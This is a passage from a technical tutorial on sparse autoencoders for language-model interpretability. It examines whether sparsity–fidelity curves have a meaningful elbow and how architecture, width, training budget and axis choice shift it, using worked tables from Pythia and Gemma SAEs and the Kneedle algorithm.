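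Zero ablation makes this worse because it is a weak baseline. The figures from Yin and colleagues imply that it adds about 7.4 to the loss of Pythia-160M, so the SAE with $k = 20$, which adds 0.35, looks excellent by comparison. Gao and colleagues report a loss recovered of 98.2% for their largest SAE on GPT-4, yet the patched model predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Mean ablation would usually be a harder test, because the average activation preserves any constant offset that the later layers depend on. If it added 3 to the loss of Pythia-160M instead of 7.4 (an invented number), the same SAE would score 88% and the shape of the curve would be easier to see.

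Cosine similarity is different, since it isn't a rescaled squared error. Suppose an SAE makes the best use of the directions it picks on a token, so that its error is perpendicular to its reconstruction. If $r$ is the share of the vector's squared length left unexplained, the cosine is $\sqrt{1-r}$. Some researchers also report the relative error norm, $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$, which is $\sqrt{r}$. In the earlier example with 20 equal features, the three measures run as follows:

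| Active latents $k$ | Squared error, $r$ | 1 − cosine | Relative error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corner is at 20 in every column, but its sharpness varies. The cosine curve falls mostly early, and its slope at the corner is half that of the squared error, whereas the relative error norm drops by half its starting value over the last five latents. The cosine also ignores length, so a reconstruction at half the correct strength still has a perfect cosine of 1, and the measure misses any uniform weakening that an L1 penalty causes.

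### Why error and loss can bend at different L0

Write $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}$ for the error on one token. For small errors, the change in the model's loss is approximately

$$L(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - L(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{T} H \boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ says how steeply the loss changes in each direction and the matrix $H$ says how strongly it curves. The first-order term is enough to show that an error along a sensitive direction can be expensive even if activations hardly vary along it. An SAE trained on squared error has no reason to avoid such errors, because it gains most by reconstructing the directions with the most variance.

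The first-order term can be positive or negative, and it probably mostly cancels over many tokens. If the model's predicted probabilities were exactly right, this term would average to zero, because the gradient would average to zero over the possible continuations of a text and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ doesn't depend on the continuation. If we treat $H$ as the same for every token and choose axes along which it has no cross terms, the remaining curvature term makes the average added loss about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i E[\delta_i^2]$, where $h_i$ is the curvature along axis $i$. The squared error is the same sum without the weights $h_i/2$.

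Unequal weights are enough to separate the bends. Suppose that each token has 20 perpendicular features, of which ten are loud, with squared strength 4, and ten are quiet, with squared strength 1. Let the loss be four times as sensitive to the directions of the quiet ones. An SAE with the correct dictionary picks the loud features first:

| Active latents $k$ | Squared error left | Added loss left |
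|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 15 | 10% | 25% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The error falls by 8 points per latent up to $k = 10$ and by 2 points per latent after that, so most readers would place the elbow at 10. The loss falls by a steady 5 points per latent until its only corner at 20, the true L0. But loss isn't always the better guide. If the quiet features had no effect on the model's predictions, the loss would reach zero at 10, and the corner would show how many features matter for prediction instead of how many are active.

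Two reconstructions can have the same sparsity and squared error but affect the model differently. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. For the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), one reconstruction shrinks the first token to (0.8, 0), and another shrinks the second to (0, 0.8). Both use one latent per token and have the same squared error, but only the first reconstruction affects a later part of the model that reads just the first coordinate.

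The same thing happens in real SAEs. Among the 4,096-latent SAEs that Yin and colleagues evaluated on Pythia-160M, a TopK SAE with 160 active latents has a lower squared error than a JumpReLU SAE with 155 (0.0130 against 0.0134) but adds more loss (0.125 against 0.116). JumpReLU sets each latent below a learned threshold to zero. The difference between the two measures is starker in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where the researchers replaced the ReLU of an existing SAE with a trainable function and fine-tuned the result at the same L0. The squared error fell by 1.8% and the added loss fell by 41%.

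Gao and colleagues found a further mismatch between squared error and loss when they changed $k$ after training. As they raised $k$ above the value used to train a TopK SAE, the squared error fell slightly further and then rose substantially, while the loss changed less. When a curve is traced by varying $k$ in a single trained SAE, the error should therefore start to rise near the training value of $k$, regardless of the number of features in the model.

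The same paper also contains evidence that error and loss usually move together. When L0 is fixed and only the width varies, added loss follows a clean power law in squared error. If the same law held at every L0, the loss curve on logarithmic axes would be a stretched copy of the error curve, with bends in the same places. The fit was made at a single L0, so a sweep over L0 is needed to check this.

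### A small sweep on Pythia

A research log of February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, reports both kinds of measure for TopK SAEs on the middle-layer residual streams of three Pythia models. Its nonstandard loss score is $2 - L(\hat{\mathbf{x}})/L(\mathbf{x})$, so the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is the added loss as a fraction of the model's original loss. For example, a shortfall of 0.628 means that patching raised the loss by about 63%. The table below gives the figures for Pythia-70M, with the slope on log-log axes between each row and the one above it.

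| $k$ | Unexplained variance | Slope | Loss shortfall | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.190 | | 0.628 | |
| 16 | 0.145 | −0.39 | 0.420 | −0.58 |
| 32 | 0.109 | −0.41 | 0.271 | −0.63 |
| 64 | 0.078 | −0.48 | 0.164 | −0.72 |

The slopes in both columns move steadily away from zero. A point of diminishing returns in the ratio sense would move them towards it, so the slopes give no support for an elbow. Both columns do look bent on ordinary axes, where a reader could plausibly put an elbow around $k = 16$ or 20. Between $k = 8$ and $k = 16$, each extra latent removes 0.0056 of the unexplained variance, but between 32 and 64 it removes only 0.0010. The corresponding figures for the loss are 0.026 and 0.0033.

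A rule that picks the smallest $k$ with an acceptable loss doesn't determine a unique $k$ either, because the result depends on how much loss is acceptable. In the log, interpolation in a longer sweep on the same layer of Pythia-70M gives about 71 active latents for a score of 0.85 and about 117 for 0.90.

Cosine similarity tells a different story for Pythia-160M:

| $k$ | Unexplained variance | 1 − cosine | Loss shortfall |
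|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.669 |
| 16 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.304 |
| 64 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.191 |

The cosine curve has a fairly convincing elbow at 32, but the elbow is specific to that measure. From 32 to 64, the unexplained variance falls by another 21% and the loss shortfall by 37%. In Pythia-410M, the cosine even gets worse over the same step, from 0.919 to 0.901, while the other two measures improve.

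The likely reason is that the cosine gives every token the same weight, whereas unexplained variance pools all tokens, so long vectors dominate. In Pythia-410M at $k = 8$, unexplained variance is 0.039. If all activations had the same length, the relative error norm would average at most $\sqrt{0.039} \approx 0.20$, but the measured average is 0.57. A minority of very long vectors must therefore account for most of the variance, and a bend in the pooled curve (or its absence) mainly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs them. The emphasis in the log is on a related problem. At $k = 8$, unexplained variance is far lower in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-70M even though the squared error per token is nearly four times as large, because the variance is about 18 times as large.

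None of this is strong evidence. The log is one author's small study, with one training seed per setting and 10 million training tokens per SAE. Retraining with more tokens changed some scores a lot. The evaluation used 200 text sequences, and the 95% interval for the loss shortfall of Pythia-70M at $k = 8$ runs from 0.52 to 0.77. The slight steepening of the slopes and the stalled cosine could easily be noise.

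### The same comparison on better-trained SAEs

The SAEBench SAEs allow a better test because each was trained on about 500 million tokens and the sweep reaches $k = 640$. (*SAEBench* (2025), the later paper on the suite, treats the sparsity–fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs.) The next table uses measurements by Yin and colleagues for the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 16,384 latents, the same width as in the log's Pythia-70M sweep. The slopes are again measured on log-log axes.

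| $k$ | Squared error × 100 | Slope | Added loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.63 | | 0.353 | |
| 40 | 2.08 | −0.34 | 0.235 | −0.59 |
| 80 | 1.59 | −0.39 | 0.154 | −0.61 |
| 160 | 1.10 | −0.53 | 0.093 | −0.73 |
| 320 | 0.52 | −1.08 | 0.036 | −1.37 |
| 640 | 0.15 | −1.79 | 0.009 | −2.00 |

Up to $k = 160$, the pattern is much like the one in Pythia-70M: the slopes steepen gently, and the loss falls faster than the error. The ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents behave similarly. Between an L0 of 44 and 336, their slopes go from −0.33 to −0.60 for the error and from −0.56 to −0.95 for the loss. None of these curves has a corner.

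The two measures can still give different impressions of the same SAEs. Each doubling of $k$ up to 320 removes roughly the same amount of squared error, between 0.49 and 0.58 in the units of the table, so the error would be close to a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical axis. On the same axes the loss would bend visibly, with an apparent elbow around $k = 40$ to $80$, because successive doublings remove 0.118, 0.081, 0.061 and 0.057.

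The loss slope is 1.7 times the error slope at the sparse end and 1.1 times at the dense end. This roughly matches the curvature approximation, which predicts a ratio of 1 when errors are small and keep the same mix of directions, because added loss should then be proportional to squared error. The ratio is higher at low $k$, presumably because the mix of directions changes as latents are added, or because the errors are too large for the approximation.

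Both columns steepen sharply beyond $k = 160$, probably because of the size of the vectors rather than a bend in the curve. The residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 entries, so an SAE with 320 active latents uses almost half as many numbers as the vector it describes. Gao and colleagues restrict their scaling law to small $k$ because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension. At $k = 640$ only 6.8% of the latents ever fire, or about 1,100, not many more than the 768 directions of an ordinary coordinate system.

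Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, provides a check, because its residual stream is three times as wide, with 2,304 entries. If the dimension sets the place where the curve steepens, the steepening should come at about three times the $k$. These are the slopes for the TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 12:

| Range of $k$ | Share of the dimension | Slope, squared error | Slope, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
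| 20 to 80 | 1–3% | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| 80 to 160 | 3–7% | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| 160 to 320 | 7–14% | −0.40 | −0.74 |
| 320 to 640 | 14–28% | −0.66 | −0.58 |

Between 160 and 320 active latents, the error slope is −0.40 in Gemma and −1.08 in Pythia, but the two models agree well when active latents are counted as a share of each model's dimension. Pythia's slope is −0.39 between 5% and 10% of its dimension and −0.53 between 10% and 21%, and Gemma's slopes at similar shares fall between and just above these values. Two models are a small sample, but this agreement would be surprising if the steepening marked a particular number of active features.

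Gemma's loss column looks straighter than its error column, but the last two losses are too coarsely rounded to show whether the apparent flattening beyond $k = 320$ is real. The evaluation computed Gemma's losses at low numerical precision, so the added loss comes in steps of 1/64, and the last two values are three steps and two steps. With that rounding, the slope between them could be anywhere from about 0 to −1.2. Searching for a corner in this part of the curve would require losses computed at higher precision.

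## Choosing the architecture, width and training budget

Each point on a trade-off curve comes from a separate training run. Most training faults affect sparse and dense runs unequally, which can create or remove a bend. A fault that raised every run's error by the same factor would leave the curve's shape unchanged on logarithmic axes. Anyone using a bend to estimate the number of features should therefore first check that the runs on either side of it were trained equally well.

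### What sets L0 in each architecture

The five common architectures use different rules to decide which latents fire, and they distort different ends of the curve.

| Architecture | What sets L0 | Likely distortion at low L0 | Likely distortion at high L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A penalty on the sum of activations | Active latents are too weak, so the error is too high | Many weak, spurious activations |
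| Gated | The same penalty, but only on the part that decides whether a latent fires | Weak features go missing | Uneven training at some sites |
| TopK | Exactly $k$ latents on every token | Crowded tokens lose features | Simple tokens have to fill surplus slots |
| BatchTopK | $k$ latents per token, on average over a batch | Blended latents | One cutoff for all latents, too low for some and too high for others |
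| JumpReLU | A penalty on the number of active latents, with a learned threshold for each | Blended latents | A few latents that fire very often |

L1 does the most damage to the curve. Suppose that every token has 20 perpendicular features, with strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the dictionary is correct. By the earlier calculation, a penalty coefficient of $\alpha$ silences features weaker than $\alpha/2$ and weakens the rest by that amount:

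| L0 | Error with L1 shrinkage | Error with correct strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 15 | 48% | 9% |
| 20 | 0–23% | 0% |

The right-hand column flattens towards 20, as expected of an elbow. The L1 column falls fairly steadily and then drops vertically at 20, because every penalty with $\alpha$ below 1 leaves all 20 latents on and only changes how weakly they activate. The same features and dictionary therefore give two curves with quite different shapes.

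Trained SAEs show the same bias. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, reports that reconstructions from L1 SAEs fell further short of the right length as the penalty rose and L0 fell. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents in L1 SAEs and re-optimised only their strengths, which reduced the error but closed only part of the gap to TopK. They also found that training with a weak penalty and keeping only the strongest latents at test time sometimes beat training with a stronger penalty. At its sparse end, an L1 curve can therefore show much more error than the same architecture could achieve.

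A Gated SAE splits the encoder into one part that determines which latents fire and another that sets their strengths, and the penalty acts only on the first. In experiments by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, this removed the shrinkage, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable fidelity. A natural L0 read off the point where the curve gets "good enough" would therefore roughly halve with the change of architecture, even though the language model stayed the same. At some sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which the researchers attributed to difficulties in training. Such a dip could easily be mistaken for a bend in the curve if the sweep has few points.

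Gao and colleagues suspect that using the same number of active latents for every token, as TopK does, is suboptimal, and they would rather constrain the average number, as BatchTopK does. But after training with BatchTopK, researchers usually replace the ranking within a batch with one fixed threshold, so L0 on new text can differ from $k$.

Reconstruction error can differ between architectures even at a similar L0. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained three types of baseline SAE on a one-layer language model. With $k = 256$, TopK left 10.0% of the variance unexplained and BatchTopK left 4.9%. JumpReLU, trained with a target L0 of 256, reached an L0 of 269.5 and left 7.9% unexplained. A curve assembled from published SAEs of mixed types could contain jumps of this size.

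Smaller differences in the code also leave a trace. In one of Baker and Li's comparisons, two SAEs differed only in the distribution of their initial weights and in whether training removed one component of the decoder's gradient. The unexplained variance was 15.4% in one and 17.2% in the other, while runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.1 points. (Both SAEs had an extra penalty on the size of activations. In a plain TopK SAE the gradient detail made no detectable difference, so the effect may not carry over.)

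### JumpReLU's plateau

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents}).$$

A latent passes its input on unchanged when that input exceeds its threshold $\theta$, so active latents don't shrink. If a feature of strength $m$ is perpendicular to the others, switching its latent off adds $m^2$ to the error and removes a penalty of $\lambda$. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and L0 is the average number of features stronger than that.

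This has an odd consequence if active features are all clearly stronger than zero. Take a correct dictionary and an average of 11 active features per token, with strengths that follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 11.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10.7 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 38% |
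| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.7 | 89% |

Increasing the penalty fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, changes L0 by only 0.3. On a trade-off plot, three of the five runs would almost overlap at an L0 of about 11, with no points to their right. The curve would have no visible corner there, because a corner needs points on both sides. A plot of L0 against the penalty shows the small change in L0 as a long flat stretch.

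Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such a stretch when they trained JumpReLU SAEs on their 50-feature toy model, whose true L0 is 11. A wide range of penalty strengths gave an L0 close to 11. They attribute this to Anthropic's training recipe, which replaces the count of active latents with a sum of $\tanh(4a)$ over their activations $a$ (for decoder directions of length one). An activation of 1 gets 99.9% of the full penalty and an activation of 0.1 gets 38%, so the penalty is nearly a count for strong activations but still has a slope for weak ones.

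The gradient suggests a further reason for the plateau. *Jumping Ahead* derives how the expected loss changes with the threshold of latent $i$:

$$\frac{\partial\, E[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(E[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's input, $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction would be if the latent stopped firing, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. Inputs may form two groups, one near zero when the feature is absent and one near its usual strength when it is present. Very few inputs then fall in between, so a threshold there barely moves, whatever the penalty.

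It is an open question whether language models show the plateau. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report it only for toy data. For Gemma-2-2B, they suspect that each latent's threshold stays near its own correct value, and that this helps explain why JumpReLU copes better than BatchTopK with a high L0. This has some support, because the spread of the thresholds grows with L0, as it might if each latent settled at a different level. But even if each latent did settle, the total would not necessarily plateau.

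A plateau is likely to be weaker in a language model, if it appears at all. It requires a gap between "absent" and "present", which interference from other features and large variation in feature strength both tend to fill. A plateau could also be an artefact of training, which estimates the gradient from inputs within a small window around the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* warns that too narrow a window makes this estimate noisy and too wide a window makes it biased. If the window is very narrow, some thresholds might stay near their starting values because too few inputs fall inside it to move them. Training from both low and high initial thresholds would test for this, since a genuine plateau should appear at the same L0 in both cases.

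Some training methods would hide an existing plateau. *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts the penalty of its L1 and JumpReLU SAEs during training until they reach a chosen L0, and Baker and Li penalise the distance from a target L0. Either method spreads the runs evenly along the horizontal axis, which makes architectures easier to compare but removes the bunching that would reveal a plateau. With a controller, if the final penalties are recorded, a plateau would still appear as a large change in penalty between neighbouring values of L0. This would be easy to check because JumpReLU is widely used. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, adopts it as the main architecture for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

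A few very frequent latents can also inflate L0. *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or at most 78 latents. Seventy of them would add at least 7 to L0, which matters much more at an L0 of 20 than at 200.

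### Width changes the number to look for

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features. An SAE this narrow can't represent everything, and it reduces the error most by covering the 25 most common features. The L0 to expect is then the average number of *those* features that are active, which the researchers put at 7.6 instead of 11. (The printed probabilities give 6.8, which is too low by the same factor as the total for all 50 features, so the ratio of 0.69 holds either way.)

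In a sweep of $k$ from 1 to 20, the latents were closest to single features near $k = 7.6$. Even there, the latents contained pieces of the 25 features that had no latent of their own. If all features are equally strong, the error of a correct 25-latent dictionary levels off at $k = 7.6$, with 31% of the squared length unexplained. A trained SAE can reach a lower error by blending the missing features into its latents, so its curve would probably keep falling past 7.6 and have a blunter corner.

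In general, the expected L0 at width $w$ is the sum of the firing probabilities of the $w$ features that the SAE covers. How fast this sum grows depends on how quickly the probabilities decline. If the $i$-th most common feature fires with probability proportional to $i^{-1/2}$, the sum grows like $\sqrt{w}$, and an SAE four times as wide should have twice the L0. However, a wider dictionary also has more room for merged latents, which lower L0. Both effects are presumably present in a language model, and nobody knows which is stronger. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that SAEs on language models are always narrower than the true number of features. If so, every natural L0 measured so far depends on the SAE's width as well as the model, and a figure like "about 100 active features per token" is incomplete without the dictionary size.

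The overall slope changes with width too. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, the slope of the error at $k = 32$ on log-log axes is about −0.14 with 32,768 latents and about −0.19 with a million, so points from different widths don't belong on one curve. At extreme width, looking for a knee or elbow becomes meaningless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, because it would have a latent for every direction.

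### Undertraining and dead latents

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, the Pythia research log, has the clearest evidence on training length. It later retrained two of its Pythia-70M settings for longer than the original 10 million tokens. The loss score is 1 if patching does no harm and 0 if it doubles the model's loss. A latent is "alive" if it fires at least once in the evaluation.

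| $k$ | Training tokens | Loss score | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 million | 0.340 | 13% |
| 8 | 50 million | 0.670 | 44% |
| 32 | 10 million | 0.731 | 62% |
| 32 | 100 million | 0.898 | 95% |

At $k = 8$, with five times as many training tokens, patching raised the loss by 33% instead of 66%. This improvement is larger than the one from doubling $k$ from 8 to 16 in the log's sweep. Even with one seed per setting, changes this large are unlikely to be noise.

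Suppose someone reran only the SAE with $k = 32$ with a larger training budget, perhaps because it looked the most useful. The added loss at $k = 16$, 32 and 64 would then be 42%, 10% and 16%. The curve would appear to have a sharp elbow at 32, but only because that SAE was trained with a larger budget than the others.

Even when every run uses the same number of tokens, the sparsest SAEs get the least training per latent. In a TopK SAE, the main loss only trains latents that fire, and a latent fires on average (tokens × $k$ / width) times during training. With 10 million tokens and 16,384 latents, this is about 4,900 times at $k = 8$ and 39,000 times at $k = 64$. Undertraining therefore probably inflates the errors of the sparsest SAEs the most. As $k$ rises, the curve falls partly because more latents may be active and partly because the SAEs are better trained. Once training is adequate,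 the second effect disappears and the curve flattens, which could produce an elbow even if nothing in the language model's activations causes one.

Dead latents add to this. In the log's sweep on Pythia-70M, the share of latents alive rises from 15% at $k = 8$ to 84% at $k = 64$, so the number in use grows from about 2,500 to 13,700. What looks like a sweep of $k$ at a fixed width is also a sweep of the effective width, by a factor of more than five. (The evaluation covered only about 51,000 tokens, so some of the latents that it counted as dead may just be rare.)

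In a related case with known features, the latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features less well at low L0. *SynthSAEBench* traces this to dead latents, though it had looked like a weakness of the architecture.

Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents in large SAEs when they took no precautions. The changes that did most to prevent this were starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. With both in place, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead. AuxK typically counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, so with that setting it would do nothing in a run as short as the one in the log.

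Wider SAEs also need more training tokens. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as width to the power 0.6, so an SAE sixteen times as wide needs about five times as many tokens. If a researcher trains every width on the same number of tokens and the bend moves, undertraining of the wider SAEs may be the cause.

### Why large k tells you little

Any vector with $d$ entries can be written exactly as a weighted sum of $d$ fixed perpendicular directions. Latents can't be negative, but an SAE can use two latents for each direction, one for each sign, and only one of the two has to fire. With $2d$ latents and $k = d$, it can therefore reconstruct every vector exactly without learning anything about the data. This means the error can reach zero at $k = d$ regardless of how many features are active in the language model.

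The effect begins well before $k = d$. An SAE can always copy the solution of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $k$ fixed directions that capture the most variance. If the data had no structure at all and varied equally in every direction, PCA would leave a share of $1 - k/d$ unexplained. On log-log axes the slope of that curve is

$$-\frac{k}{d-k},$$

or −0.11 at a tenth of the dimension, −0.33 at a quarter, −1 at half and −3 at three quarters. Even pure noise gives a curve that bends sharply downwards as $k$ approaches $d$.

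Gao and colleagues saw trained SAEs move towards this kind of solution in GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$. Among the 768 latents that fired most often, they found many dense ones from about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$. Many of their trends between $k$ and reconstruction error "bend significantly" at around the same point, and at $k = 512$ the width of the dictionary made much less difference to the error. This bend reflects the size of the vector.

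Baker and Li worked well within this range, with $k = 256$ in 512 dimensions and 2,048 latents. In their TopK SAEs, 99.3% of the latents fired at least once in a million tokens, so hardly any were dead by the usual definition. But a count of dead latents would have missed how unevenly they fired. A minority accounted for most of the activations, while 75% fired less than a tenth as often as they would have if all latents had fired equally often.

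### A checklist for the sweep

1. Use one architecture, one width and one version of the code for the whole curve. BatchTopK is a reasonable default, because it fixes the average L0 without forcing every token to the same count. Avoid plain L1.
2. Measure L0 on the evaluation text, with the activation rule used there, and plot that value instead of the target.
3. Start every run from a fresh initialisation, or lower L0 gradually from above. Never start from a sparser SAE.
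4. Train until more tokens stop helping. Double the budget at the sparsest points first, and continue until the change in error is small compared with the bend in question.
5. Report for every point how many latents are alive and how unevenly they fire. If the number in use changes a lot near the bend, suspect the training.
6. Train several seeds at the points around the bend. The change of slope should be much larger than the spread between seeds.
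7. Keep $k$ well below the dimension of the activations, preferably under a fifth of it, and draw the PCA curve on the same plot. A bend where the two curves approach each other says little about features.
8. Repeat the sweep at two or more widths, each trained to convergence, and report the location of the bend together with the width.
9. Add a JumpReLU sweep over a wide range of penalties, without a controller, and plot L0 against the penalty. Start from both low and high thresholds.
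10. Run the same code on synthetic data with a known L0 and a clear corner. If the corner doesn't appear there, a smooth curve from a language model is no evidence that the model lacks one.

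## Choosing the axes and the range of the sweep

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that researchers mostly use trade-off plots to compare training methods. The axes hardly matter for that, because a curve that lies below another stays below it when you stretch an axis or make it logarithmic. But where a bend appears, and often whether there is one at all, depends on the units of the error, the type of axis, and the range of the sweep.

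### Curvature changes with the units

People who manage computer systems often try to run a server at the "knee" of its queueing curve, which shows how response time grows with utilisation. *Does the Knee in a Queuing Curve Exist* (Ley, 2009) draws one such curve twice, changing only the scale of the vertical axis. The curve seems to start rising steeply at about 70% utilisation in one chart and above 90% in the other.

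The usual mathematical definition of a bend is the point of greatest curvature. For a curve $y = f(x)$, the curvature is

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{|f''(x)|}{\left(1 + f'(x)^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

which measures how quickly the curve changes direction as one moves along it. If we multiply all the $y$ values by $c$, this becomes

$$\frac{c\,|f''|}{\left(1 + c^2 f'^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

A larger $c$ raises the curvature through the numerator where the curve is flat, but lowers it where the curve is steep because the denominator grows faster. The peak therefore moves towards the flatter part of the curve.

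This accounts for Ley's two charts. The average response time at utilisation $u$ is $1/(1-u)$ service times, where a service time is the time it takes to serve one request. On a square chart that is $H$ service times high, the curvature peaks at $u = 1 - 1/\sqrt{H}$, which is 68% for $H = 10$ and 90% for $H = 100$. Ley also computed the curvature without rescaling and found the peak at 0%, the value the formula gives for $H = 1$.

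The same thing happens with an SAE whose error follows $k^{-0.5}$. This is a power law, so no $k$ is special, but the curvature of $c\,k^{-0.5}$ still peaks at $k = (c^2/5)^{1/3}$, where $c$ depends on the units of the error. The peak is at $k = 0.58$ if the error is a fraction ($c = 1$), which is below a single active latent, at 12.6 if it is in per cent ($c = 100$), and at 58 if it is in parts per thousand ($c = 1000$).

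Fok and Ye (2024), in *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data*, argue that a knee shouldn't depend on the units, so they rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 before they compute the curvature. If the data span a width $A$ and a height $B$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde\kappa = \frac{\frac{A^2}{B}\,|f''|}{\left(1 + \left(\frac{A}{B} f'\right)^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

Their example is an S-shaped curve that rises to 5 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Rescaling moves its knee from about 0.93 to about 0.77. After rescaling, the units no longer matter, but $A$ and $B$ still depend on which runs are in the sweep. For $k^{-0.5}$, the rescaled curvature peaks at $k \approx 69$ in a sweep from 16 to 256 and at $k \approx 162$ in a sweep from 16 to 1,024.

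### Kneedle

Kneedle, a popular algorithm for finding bends automatically, also starts by rescaling. On a falling trade-off curve it works as follows:

1. Smooth the measured points with a spline.
2. Rescale L0 and the error so that each runs from 0 to 1. The sparsest run is then at (0, 1) and the densest at (1, 0).
3. Draw a straight line between these two points.
4. Find the point of the curve farthest below the line, which is where $1 - \tilde{x} - \tilde{y}$ is largest.
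5. Report it as a bend if the gap shrinks enough afterwards. A sensitivity setting determines how much is enough.

Take $k^{-0.5}$ on a sweep from 16 to 256, where the error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The run at $k = 64$ has an error of 0.125, so its rescaled coordinates are $\tilde{x} = 48/240 = 0.2$ and $\tilde{y} = 0.0625/0.1875 = 0.33$, and the gap is 0.47. The gap is largest where the curve runs parallel to the line. For a sweep from $a$ to $b$ this happens at

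$$k^* = \left(\sqrt{ab}\;\frac{\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}}{2}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Only the end points of the sweep enter this formula. Making an axis logarithmic before step 2 changes the answer again:

| Axes | Sweep 16–256 | Sweep 16–1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 74 | 174 |
| Logarithmic $k$ | 55 | 90 |
| Logarithmic error | 87 | 242 |
| Both logarithmic | none | none |

With both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, so there is no gap between it and the line joining its ends for Kneedle to maximise. In the other cases, Kneedle will find a point, because any falling curve that keeps flattening has a point farthest from that line. The sensitivity setting does little to prevent this, since the gaps are large and smooth.

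In kneed, the usual Python implementation, the user has to specify whether the curve rises or falls and which way it bends, according to its *API Reference*. The defaults are for a rising curve that levels off, so both are wrong for an ordinary trade-off curve. The documentation describes the result as the point of maximum curvature, which is roughly but not exactly what the method finds (74 against 69 in this example).

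Real SAEs show the same dependence. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M whose added loss appeared in an earlier table, with $k$ from 20 to 640, Kneedle selects $k = 160$ on linear axes, or 80 if the sweep stops at 320. With a logarithmic $k$ axis, it selects 80 for the full sweep. With both axes logarithmic, no point lies below the line joining the endpoints, because the slope only gets steeper. Each of these plots is defensible, so a researcher could choose the one that supports a preferred answer.

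Fixing the ends of the plot would remove the dependence on range. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) suggests something similar for k-means, a method that sorts data points into $k$ clusters. The error is zero when there are as many clusters as data points, so Schubert would use that point and zero error to set the scale, whatever range the researcher tried. The natural ends for an SAE are $k = 0$, where the unexplained variance is 1, and $k = d$, the dimension of the activations, where it can reach 0. For the curve $k^{-0.5}$, Kneedle's point is then $(d/2)^{2/3}$, which is 53 for Pythia-160M ($d = 768$) and 110 for Gemma-2-2B ($d = 2{,}304$). The point now depends on $d$ instead of the range.

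### Real corners under the same treatment

If every token has $s$ equally strong features and the dictionary is correct, Kneedle on linear axes returns $s$ for any sweep that includes a run at $s$ and runs on both sides of it. A logarithmic $k$ axis makes the straight descent before $s$ bulge upwards, but Kneedle still returns $s$.

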